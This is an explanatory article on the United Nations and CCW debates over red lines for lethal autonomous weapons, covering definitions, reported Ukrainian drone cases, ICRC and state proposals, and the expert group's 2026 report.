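# Red lines on lethal autonomous weapons in the CCW and United Nations debates

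## Autonomous weapons and the forums that discuss them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. Since 2013, governments have debated at the United Nations whether to draw red lines on these weapons. A red line forbids a kind of weapon or use outright, whereas other rules limit how armed forces use a weapon they may lawfully have. Most of the debate takes place in Geneva among the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The rest takes place in the General Assembly in New York. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, and the CCW's most recent Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one.

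### From activation to attack

A person first launches an autonomous weapon or switches it on. Its sensors then measure the surroundings (heat, light, shape, movement, weight, sound, radio signals), and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. If the readings match, it strikes. This account comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The user does not know which person or object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. Neil Davison writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

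An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine that explodes under a person's weight fits the definition, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Machine learning makes it even harder to know what will trigger a weapon. Software that has built its own model from training data is often so opaque that, as Davison points out, the user may not even know what kind of thing will set it off.

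With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a pilot watches the video feed, picks the target and sends the drone into it. The ICRC would not call such a drone an autonomous weapon even if it navigates by itself, or "locks on" to a vehicle the pilot has picked and follows it through the last seconds of flight, because a person chose the target. Decision-support software, which analyses data and recommends targets for an officer to accept or reject, falls outside the definition for the same reason. But an officer who approves every recommendation unread has in effect let the software choose the targets, so this second distinction depends on how carefully the officer reviews them.

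The standard example of an autonomous weapon already in service is a warship's close-in defence system, a fast-firing gun coupled to a radar. An anti-ship missile flying low over the water may leave the crew only seconds to react, so in automatic mode the system tracks approaching objects and fires on those that move like an incoming missile. A sailor supervises and can stop it. The gun fires at objects that are military by nature, usually in places with few civilians, and most autonomous weapons in service have worked under similar constraints. The ICRC worries that these constraints are loosening as armed forces look to use mobile weapons, over wider areas and against a broader range of targets.

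### What the evidence from Ukraine shows

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya-type winged drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Several outlets relayed a New York Times investigation of the strike, including The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), but not all with the same confidence. Ruberry's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), stated the drone's autonomy as fact. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, attributed the claim to Ukraine.

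The caution is warranted. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the fullest of these summaries, lists what Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators reported. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so the experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and examine its code. They said the code showed the kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

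The evidence that the drone flew unpiloted is strong. The claim that it chose what to hit is plausible and detailed, but nobody outside Ukraine is reported to have checked it. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody steered the drone at the end, but it does not show that the drone chose its target, because a missile that follows stored terrain images to a fixed point needs no antenna either. The case for autonomous *selection* rests on the code, and the people who read it belong to one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, each with its Nvidia module, but the published article did not include the wreckage of the drone that did the killing.

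Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely accurate, a human made part of the choice. Meduza describes an operator who programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where the drone picks out an object such as a propane tank. The drone is still an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because it matches what its sensors detect to a profile and strikes. A target can thus be chosen at more than one level, in this case the place and the object, so a rule that requires a human choice has to specify the level.

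Systems that lock on to a target after a human choice are far more common. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), a Czech report, describes tests that Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, ran with the defence ministry. Drones from seven makers had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without further help from the pilot, and six makers passed. Brave1 also reported that successful hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The operator still decides when to activate the autonomous mode, so these drones appear to be permitted under most proposed red lines, although little more than a software change may be needed to make them prohibited.

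Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. By August nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. In *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("Without an operator and without a link"), Шподарева (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone developer said fully autonomous drones may have killed people in a trial about two years earlier. That claim rests on one developer's recollection, which is weaker evidence than the Zaporizhzhia wreckage.

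### Duties that fall on people

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The law also bans any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the Protocol's parties to review the legality of new weapons before they adopt them.

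All of these duties bind people. The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply the law only through human decisions, and the treaty text on precautions refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine cannot owe a duty or stand trial, even if it can measure and classify. Whether a building has become a military target or a soldier is surrendering depends on changing circumstances, and under the law somebody is expected to judge them and answer for the judgement.

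A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over ten kilometres of road for six hours must judge in advance every strike it could make there, including one on a farmer's lorry with the outline of a troop carrier. A larger area or a longer period makes the strikes harder to foresee. The user also cannot fulfil the duty to call off an attack if they can neither watch the weapon nor stop it. The ICRC concludes that the law may sometimes require a commander to choose a different weapon that leaves time for a human to intervene.

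The ICRC is an advocate in this debate, and not all governments accept its reading of the law. In 2023 its president joined the UN Secretary-General in calling for a treaty. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters that Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient, while other governments see gaps in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Almost everyone accepts that the law applies, but states disagree about what it already forbids, and the ICRC begins its case for written rules from that disagreement.

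### One forum that needs consensus and one that votes

The CCW is a framework treaty. It contains general provisions, while separate protocols set the rules on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that consent to it. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

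The 128 parties meet every year and hold a Review Conference, which can consider new protocols, roughly every five years. The CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) traces this schedule back to the 1990s. Between meetings, the parties can give a subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and it is open to all parties. Its mandate sets what it must produce, by when, and whether it may negotiate.

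The parties decide by consensus at every stage, so a single government can block a mandate, a report or a protocol by objecting. At their annual meeting in November 2023, the parties could not agree even to confirm their rules of procedure, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2023). Defenders of consensus usually argue that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and that a protocol they have all accepted is worth more than one they ignore. But it also lets the most reluctant party determine how fast the negotiations move. The parties adopted their latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

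Supporters of a prohibition point to the CCW's 1995 protocol, which banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had fielded them. The ICRC considers this one of the most successful cases of humanitarian disarmament, because it prevented the injuries altogether and because states find it easy to comply when they have nothing to give up. The ban also did not stop the development of lasers for use against equipment.

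The precedent fits autonomous weapons only in part. The 1995 protocol banned a narrow class of weapon, defined by the injury it was designed to cause. Many kinds of weapon can be autonomous, and navies and air defences already rely on autonomy, so a ban on all of it would come decades late. The precedent fits better for kinds that armies have hardly begun to use, such as weapons that seek out and attack people who match a profile. If the reports from Ukraine are right, time is running out to act before their use spreads.

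The CCW parties restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but a large majority of states still found them too weak. In 1997 those states concluded a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. All 193 UN members belong to it. Disarmament resolutions go first to its First Committee and then to the full Assembly. These resolutions are recommendations. They can show how many governments hold a view, request reports and convene talks, but they do not legally oblige any state to give up a weapon. The Assembly can also adopt treaties. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference negotiating it, and the Assembly adopted the text by vote within a week. The treaty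 binds only the states that join it.

### From the first talks to the 2023 mandate

The subject reached the UN in 2013, when Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged governments to halt work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules. That November the CCW parties decided to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Also in 2013, Article 36, a British organisation named after the weapons-review provision, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate as a term for the control people should keep over every use of force. The phrase caught on quickly, perhaps because governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it required, and it still has no agreed definition.

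In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up the formal expert group. Campaigners had reason to be hopeful because, as Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) pointed out, earlier CCW expert groups had led to binding protocols. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, this group first produced principles. It affirmed a set of them in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, and the annual meeting endorsed all eleven that November. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they prohibit nothing. In 2021 the group could not agree on any conclusions about what should follow, with proposals ranging from a binding treaty to no new measures.

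On 17 November 2023, the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ...". The group's previous mandate had referred loosely to "possible measures". The phrase "without prejudging its nature" made agreement possible because it left open whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a political declaration. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could both accept the wording and keep working for the outcome they preferred. The group could draft elements but had no authority to negotiate a treaty. It would meet for ten days a year, finish preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference, which would have to decide how to use the elements.

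## The 2023 joint appeal and the rival proposals for what to prohibit

In October 2023, six weeks before the CCW parties agreed on that mandate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments to go much further. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they urged world leaders to negotiate a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They wanted it to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict and machines with "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit where, when and for how long armed forces could use them, what they could strike and with how much force. A human would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

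Guterres and Spoljaric did not explain why they chose 2026. Guterres had already proposed that year in July 2023, and the next CCW Review Conference was due then, so the date at least fit the diplomatic calendar. The deadline was not binding, and the Russian Foreign Ministry objects to "artificial deadlines" on this subject. Le Poidevin reported that in March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters that governments would realistically miss the 2026 deadline.

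On 25 August 2026 the two leaders renewed their call in a statement published by the ICRC. In 2023 they had described the targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that the world must not cross, and now they wrote that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing it. They set no new date for finishing a treaty, but asked for negotiations to begin at once and named the CCW's November Review Conference as the clearest path to them. The renewed call is vaguer about the rules themselves. It repeats the demand for prohibitions and restrictions without listing any, perhaps because the expert group was already considering a draft and a rival list would have distracted from it. As the Associated Press noted in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), the leaders stopped short of asking for a blanket ban. They had not asked for one in 2023 either.

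In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric called it "unacceptably dangerous" to let machine learning control autonomous weapons, because such software "writes itself". That passage has since disappeared. Taken literally, it would forbid any autonomous weapon that recognises targets with a trained model, which is how most new ones are likely to work. "Writes itself" was also a loose description, because engineers usually train a recognition model and then freeze it. A frozen model does not rewrite itself in the field, although it can still make errors on scenes unlike anything in its training data.

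### The Red Cross's two prohibitions

The appeal is based on the ICRC's position of 12 May 2021, which recommends prohibiting two kinds of autonomous weapons: those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and those designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use (for example, only where no civilians are present). It also wants effective human supervision of these weapons, with time to intervene.

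The difficulty with the first prohibition is the word "sufficiently", because every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable and somebody has to decide how much is too much. When the position appeared, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that if the recommendations caught on, the debate would turn to what counts as an unpredictable weapon.

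The second prohibition is clearer and goes further beyond existing law, because it would protect enemy soldiers whom an army may lawfully shoot. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban any system that can be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The 1997 landmine treaty uses the quoted phrase to define an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

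The most demanding restriction would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. The law also lets armies attack civilian objects that have become military through their use, such as the ICRC's example of a bus that carries troops. Unlike a tank, however, the bus may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon finds it.

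### Three weapons under these rules

The warship's missile-defence gun would clearly not be prohibited, because its target profile describes missiles, not people, and its crew can foresee and stop its fire. It would fall under the restrictions, which it already mostly meets. Those restrictions would still limit a captain who wanted to leave the gun in automatic mode near a civilian flight path.

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. One that seeks radars detects transmissions that match a stored list and flies at the source. The radar's crew may die, but the target profile describes an object, so the ban on targeting people does not apply, and military radars are military objectives by nature. Whether the first prohibition, on unpredictable weapons, applies depends on the mission. Almost every possible strike is foreseeable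 if a commander sends the munition over a known air-defence battery for twenty minutes, but may not be if the munition spends six hours along a busy coast, among airport radars and the navigation radars of merchant ships. Since the ICRC's wording covers weapons "designed or used" unpredictably, the same munition could be lawful on one mission and prohibited on the next. Many such munitions could also work without a radio link, which makes supervision a problem, and it is unclear whether a self-destruct timer would satisfy a requirement for timely deactivation.

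A drone that picks out people falls under the second prohibition however accurate it is, even if it strikes only armed soldiers. The case is less clear if officers load photographs of wanted fighters and the drone searches for their faces, because a human has drawn up the list but the machine finds the match. At the expert group's meeting of 3 March 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), the ICRC argued that the definition should cover such weapons. It used "identify" for drawing up a list or profile and "select" for matching a particular person or object against it, and said that a machine that only selects is autonomous enough to be covered. Israel wanted the definition to require that a weapon independently identify, select and engage its target, because a looser definition might include ordinary homing missiles. Under the ICRC's meaning of "identify", Israel's definition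 would not cover the face-matching drone.

A ban on target profiles that represent people might miss the drone that looks for pickup trucks because fighters ride in them, since its profile represents a vehicle. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would rule it out, because a pickup is not such an object. The Russian drone strike at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station killed three people. If the drone was looking for a propane tank, as the Ukrainian account suggests, a ban on targeting people would not have covered the strike, but the "by nature" limit would have. Although this limit is classed as a restriction, it would rule out more of the strikes that worry people than that label implies. In August 2026 the ICRC complained that the expert group's draft report contained neither this limit nor the ban on targeting people.

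### A treaty draft and a restatement of the law

The most complete treaty text comes from a mostly Latin American group, Argentina and ten other states. Their *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) centres on meaningful human control, which it defines as enough human judgement and intervention to keep people responsible for decisions to use a weapon. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, interact with it and abort its operation. States could not develop, possess, transfer or use an autonomous weapon if its functions are designed for attacks outside such control "and" its use does not comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience.

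Read literally, that "and" makes the two conditions cumulative, so a weapon outside human control would be prohibited only if its use also broke the law or offended public conscience. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended this, and the next paragraph of the draft separately obliges states to retain meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life. A state using a radar-seeking munition that nobody can recall would have trouble meeting that duty. The draft has no specific prohibition on the person-seeking drone, which is a retreat. Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded that ten states had argued for a protocol banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and eight of them went on to sponsor the 2022 draft.

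Three more sponsors had joined by 2023, according to a document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Since then the sponsors have shifted their effort to the "rolling text", a series of drafts of the elements that the 2023 mandate asked for, written by the expert group's chair from 2024 to 2026. In March 2025 Sierra Leone, one of the sponsors, welcomed how far the draft protocol and the rolling text had converged. That November, the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil and 43 other states, including twelve of the fourteen sponsors, treated the rolling text as a sufficient basis for negotiations. The sponsors no longer depend on Draft Protocol VI to get a treaty, though it still shows what they want.

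The main competing text came from the United States and its allies. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), submitted by Australia and five other states, would forbid states to design autonomous weapons that target civilians or spread terror among them, that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or for whose attacks commanders and operators would not be responsible. Hardly any army would say it wants such weapons. A more substantive provision would let states develop autonomous weapons only if humans can anticipate and control their effects as the principles of distinction and proportionality require. This is close to the ICRC's first prohibition, although the sponsors present it as something the law already requires. The last article states that the draft creates no legal obligation.

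Under these articles, an army could use a drone that picks out people if it distinguishes fighters from civilians reliably enough in the circumstances. The sponsors even write that commanders "may need to consider" an autonomous weapon when using it could be a feasible precaution, so the law may favour such a weapon if it would spare more civilians than the alternatives. The ICRC instead presumes that autonomous weapons should not be used against people.

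States have continued to sponsor the draft articles since their first session. *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, in an archive run by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, lists ten sponsors for that year's version. The archive's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists eleven, including Poland, Czechia and the three Baltic states. The United States still opposed any new binding instrument in March 2026.

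### China's narrow ban and Russia's refusal

China, unlike the United States and Russia, has proposed a legally binding ban, but on a class of weapon that may never exist. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) calls an autonomous weapon "unacceptable" if it has five characteristics together:

- it carries a lethal payload;
- no human intervenes at any point in its task;
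- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

A manufacturer could escape the ban by fitting an off switch. The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, including those that kill without regard to their target. A person-seeking drone would be prohibited only if it also had the other defects.

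China's second class, "acceptable" weapons, must always remain under human control, and humans must be able to suspend them at any time. Many plausible autonomous weapons would fit neither class, and China has not said which rules would govern them. For example, a radar-seeking munition without a radio link is not acceptable because humans cannot suspend it, but it is not unacceptable either because it does not kill at random or evolve.

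Observers have long been suspicious of Beijing's motives. When China called for a ban in April 2018, it proposed banning only the use of the weapons, not their development. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) pointed out that China's air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, Gerald Mako found that China's five-part test had not changed through the 2025 sessions and found no new Chinese papers by early 2026. China supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope.

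Russia opposes any new prohibition. Its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) rejects a binding instrument, a moratorium and the division of weapons into "bad" and "good" ones. Russia accepts that humans must keep control but leaves the form of that control to each state. It also agrees that limits on targets, duration and area could make these weapons more predictable and help armies obey the law. These limits largely match the ICRC's restrictions, but Russia objects to making them an international obligation.

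In June 2026, Russia (2026) still considered it premature to discuss prohibitions before states agree on terminology, and wanted the expert group to continue under a new mandate after that year. Definitions are a real difficulty, as the argument over "identify" shows. But in a forum that works by consensus, a state that insists on agreeing on definitions first can postpone the rest of the discussion indefinitely.

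### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that the official who gives an autonomous weapon its task and orders its use is responsible for the result, as with any other weapon. Critics reply that this leaves an accountability gap. If a commander releases a properly tested weapon in good faith and it kills a family, the state may owe reparations, but there may have been no crime, because criminal law generally requires intent or at least recklessness.

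The same can happen when an ordinary missile malfunctions, and few people see this as a gap in the law of war, which has never punished every honest mistake. Commanders could already argue that they did not foresee an error, but autonomy may make that defence available far more often. A commander who cannot know which vehicle the weapon will strike can plausibly plead ignorance about most of its errors, unless a rule sets how much a commander must be able to foresee before launching it.

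The better argument for new rules, which Guterres and Spoljaric also made in 2023, is that states read the existing law differently. Russia conceded much of this premise in its 2026 paper, which describes a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing law applies to military AI as necessary for states to meet their obligations. If states need that understanding and do not have it, existing law is not sufficient in practice. That does not mean only a treaty can supply a shared understanding. The US-led draft articles are an attempt to do so without one, but it is unclear whether governments would follow an interpretation that they remain free to abandon.

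### Fewer errors, or a denial of dignity

Machines do not panic, tire or take revenge, so Russia argues that autonomy can reduce attacks on civilians caused by an operator's error or mental state. The US-led articles likewise say that the technology could improve civilian protection. This is possible, and easy to believe of a gun that shoots down missiles, but neither of the two Russian papers offers any measurements for weapons that must distinguish fighters from civilians.

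In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Mako tries to test the claim against the war in Ukraine. He reports that civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120 percent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured, and concludes that Russia's AI-assisted systems have weakened compliance with the law. The figures do not quite support that conclusion, because many of these drones have human pilots who watch the video feed to the end, and Mako himself describes pilots hunting civilians deliberately. Such attacks are evidence of the pilots' intentions, and we can infer little from them about how often an autonomous weapon would err. They also suggest a problem for the other side of the debate, since human control protects civilians only when the human wants to protect them.

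The objection from dignity holds that it is wrong for a person to die because sensor readings matched a profile, even if the match was correct and the person was a lawful target, since no human being considered whether to kill them. Evan Garcia, then the Philippine ambassador in Geneva, told the Philippine News Agency that the draft protocol was meant to stop machines from "reducing humans to mere data sets".

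Artillery crews also kill people they never see or think about individually, though a defender of the dignity objection can answer that somebody at least chose to strike that place at that moment. Tanks pose a harder problem. The ICRC would allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside, and it is difficult to see why the crew's dignity counts for less than that of a soldier on foot. The best answer is probably practical, since tanks are easier to recognise than fighters, and a person on foot may be wounded, surrendering or a civilian. Those are good reasons for the ICRC's line. Supporters of the ban usually rely on both the practical argument and the one from dignity, but better machines could in principle weaken the first without affecting the second.

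Russia denies that ethics alone can justify prohibiting a weapon. The US-led group is less dismissive in its draft, which traces the principles of humanitarian law partly to "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience.

### Checking compliance

A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone waits for a human to choose its target, and a software update can change this overnight. Sceptics conclude that a ban would restrain only honest states. The usual alternative is to rely on testing, design standards and legal reviews under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol.

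But outsiders cannot check those reviews either. Russia stresses that the article does not oblige states to reveal the results of their reviews, and it rejects any mandatory mechanism for autonomous weapons. Mako complains that China lets outsiders see very little of its review process. Verification is therefore a problem for every proposal, including the proposal to do nothing new. Draft Protocol VI would ask for annual reports and openness about development but, like the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, would not provide for inspections.

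Some rules are nonetheless easier to check than others. A requirement of human control is among the hardest, because an officer who approves everything the machine suggests can leave the same records as one who considers each suggestion. GCSP (2024), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warned the expert group that people defer more to machines as the machines become more autonomous, which can leave human control "nominal". A rule about what a weapon may target is easier to check because the weapon itself can contain evidence, such as the target types that Ukrainian investigators say they found in the Zaporizhzhia drone's code. Encryption could have kept them from reading the code, and they examined it only after three people were dead, but a ban on target profiles of people would at least have given them something specific to look for.

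## The expert group's text, 2024 to 2026

The expert group worked from the rolling text of its chair, Robert in den Bosch, rather than from any of the rival proposals. In the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a set of remarks to diplomats, he called the text his "best guess" at the elements of a possible instrument. The text's five parts covered the definition of the weapons, the applicable law, prohibitions and human control, precautions during a weapon's life, and accountability.

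The main versions of the text date from November 2024, May 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, put the June version into a draft report in July 2026, and UNODA lists a revised draft from 3 September. The group adopted the final report by consensus the next day, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

### What the last session removed

The last session opened on 31 August with most supporters of a treaty trying to protect the July draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the first meeting, records the African parties' request that no change weaken the draft's core elements. Much of the weakening came on the final day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15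 hours revising the text with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, while many other delegations had just over half that number.

The Post and Human Rights Watch both hold the United States and Russia responsible for the changes.

| Provision | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons must operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner | Deleted | Washington Post |
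| Users must take ethical considerations into account | Deleted | Washington Post |
| Humans must review targets identified by AI before an attack | Deleted | Washington Post |
| Explainability and traceability | Deleted | Human Rights Watch |
| References to design and development | Deleted | Human Rights Watch |
| Legal framework | Narrowed from international law to humanitarian law | Human Rights Watch |

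The Post relied on documents and three anonymous sources, and neither government answered its questions. Part of the story was already public. At a preparatory meeting the week after the group adopted its report, Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that "a few delegations" had brought at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria did not name the delegations, and the press summaries do not show which of the two governments asked for which deletion.

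Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays the Post's observation that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains clauses similar to the deleted ones. This apparent inconsistency is less surprising because a government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update this one.

### The definition in paragraph 25

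Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, analyses the adopted definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

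The words "operating together" replaced a stricter test. The November 2024 draft used the term "integrated combination" and the June 2026 draft "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts that the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, would have stayed outside the definition because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a launcher somewhere else may fire. All of these parts operate together at least for a moment, and their roles can change from one strike to the next.

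Sari argues that "capable" widens the definition further, because a sensor that could contribute to an autonomous attack might count as part of the weapon. Its owner might then have to conduct a legal review of it under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol. In den Bosch had told delegates on 31 August that the new wording "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and only avoided terms that they might understand differently. Sari is right to doubt this, since "operating together" does not specify how closely a part must be tied to the weapon. But the practical risk is probably modest, because the definition prohibits nothing by itself and only determines which systems the other paragraphs apply to.

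A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the understandings on which the group had worked, and a United Nations transcript records them. The words "capable of" apply to everything that follows them in the definition. A system's design purpose and primary function do not matter; the group had considered definitions based on these and not adopted them. A warship's missile-defence gun with an automatic mode therefore appears to meet the definition even when the crew aims it by hand.

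His statement also partly answers the question, disputed between Israel and the ICRC, of who "identifies" a target. If an officer tells a drone to attack any tank in a valley, the officer has set a category and the drone chooses which tank to hit, so the definition covers the drone. If the officer picks out a particular column of tanks, the officer has determined a "specific group of targets", and the drone appears to fall outside the definition. The definition would cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia if the Ukrainian account is right, since the operator chose the place and the drone chose the object. A drone that searches for the faces of fighters on a wanted list is harder to classify. Because officers drew up the list, a government could call it a specific group of targets and exempt a weapon that the ICRC wanted the definition to cover.

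Some delegations had asked for a reference to lethality, which led to the phrase about loss of life, although Human Rights Watch had wanted to drop the word "lethal" altogether. The phrase does not specify how likely a death must be or whether it must be the aim of the attack. On the chair's reading, the capability to kill is enough, so the phrase covers a radar-seeking munition that can kill the radar's crew and nearly anything else with an explosive warhead. It seems to exclude a system that can only injure people or wreck equipment. A government that wants a narrower scope could still argue that a weapon built to hit unoccupied objects kills only by accident. Nobody challenged the chair's reading at that meeting, but the parties adopted only the paragraph, not his statement.

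The last phrase is less precise than it was in the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), where the human operator did not intervene "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. Paragraph 25 does not specify when an intervention has to take place or how much thought it requires. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it has presumably intervened, while a sailor who watches the gun and does nothing presumably has not, although the result would be the same for the people under attack.

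### Prohibitions that mostly restate the law

Governments dispute little in the legal part of the December draft, whose main point was that humanitarian law applies fully to the development and use of these weapons. The narrowing in the last session mainly affects human rights law, which allows lethal force only when absolutely necessary. That narrowing may be incomplete, because in den Bosch later described human control as serving compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a wider category than humanitarian law.

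The July draft set out its prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34. In the December wording, states may not use autonomous weapons that:

- by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are otherwise incapable of lawful use;
- have effects in attack that users cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use";
- make civilians or civilian objects the target of an attack.

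The bans on indiscriminate weapons and on attacking civilians repeat existing law. The ban on unforeseeable effects is more useful because it specifies what a commander must establish before launching an autonomous weapon. It resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but its threshold comes from existing law, so states can still disagree about how much foresight the law requires. The ICRC itself described this prohibition as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

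Another paragraph of the December draft did go beyond the law on use. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, although they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers criticized the exception as a loophole. The chair replied that it came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The observers pointed out that the convention bans those munitions outright and requires states to report what they keep, whereas the draft did not require reporting.

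The adopted report still restricts systems that cannot operate within the law of armed conflict, according to IANS. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" in paragraphs 31, 32 and 34, among others, reflects each state's existing obligations. If other governments read these paragraphs the same way, the report has not made any previously lawful weapon unlawful.

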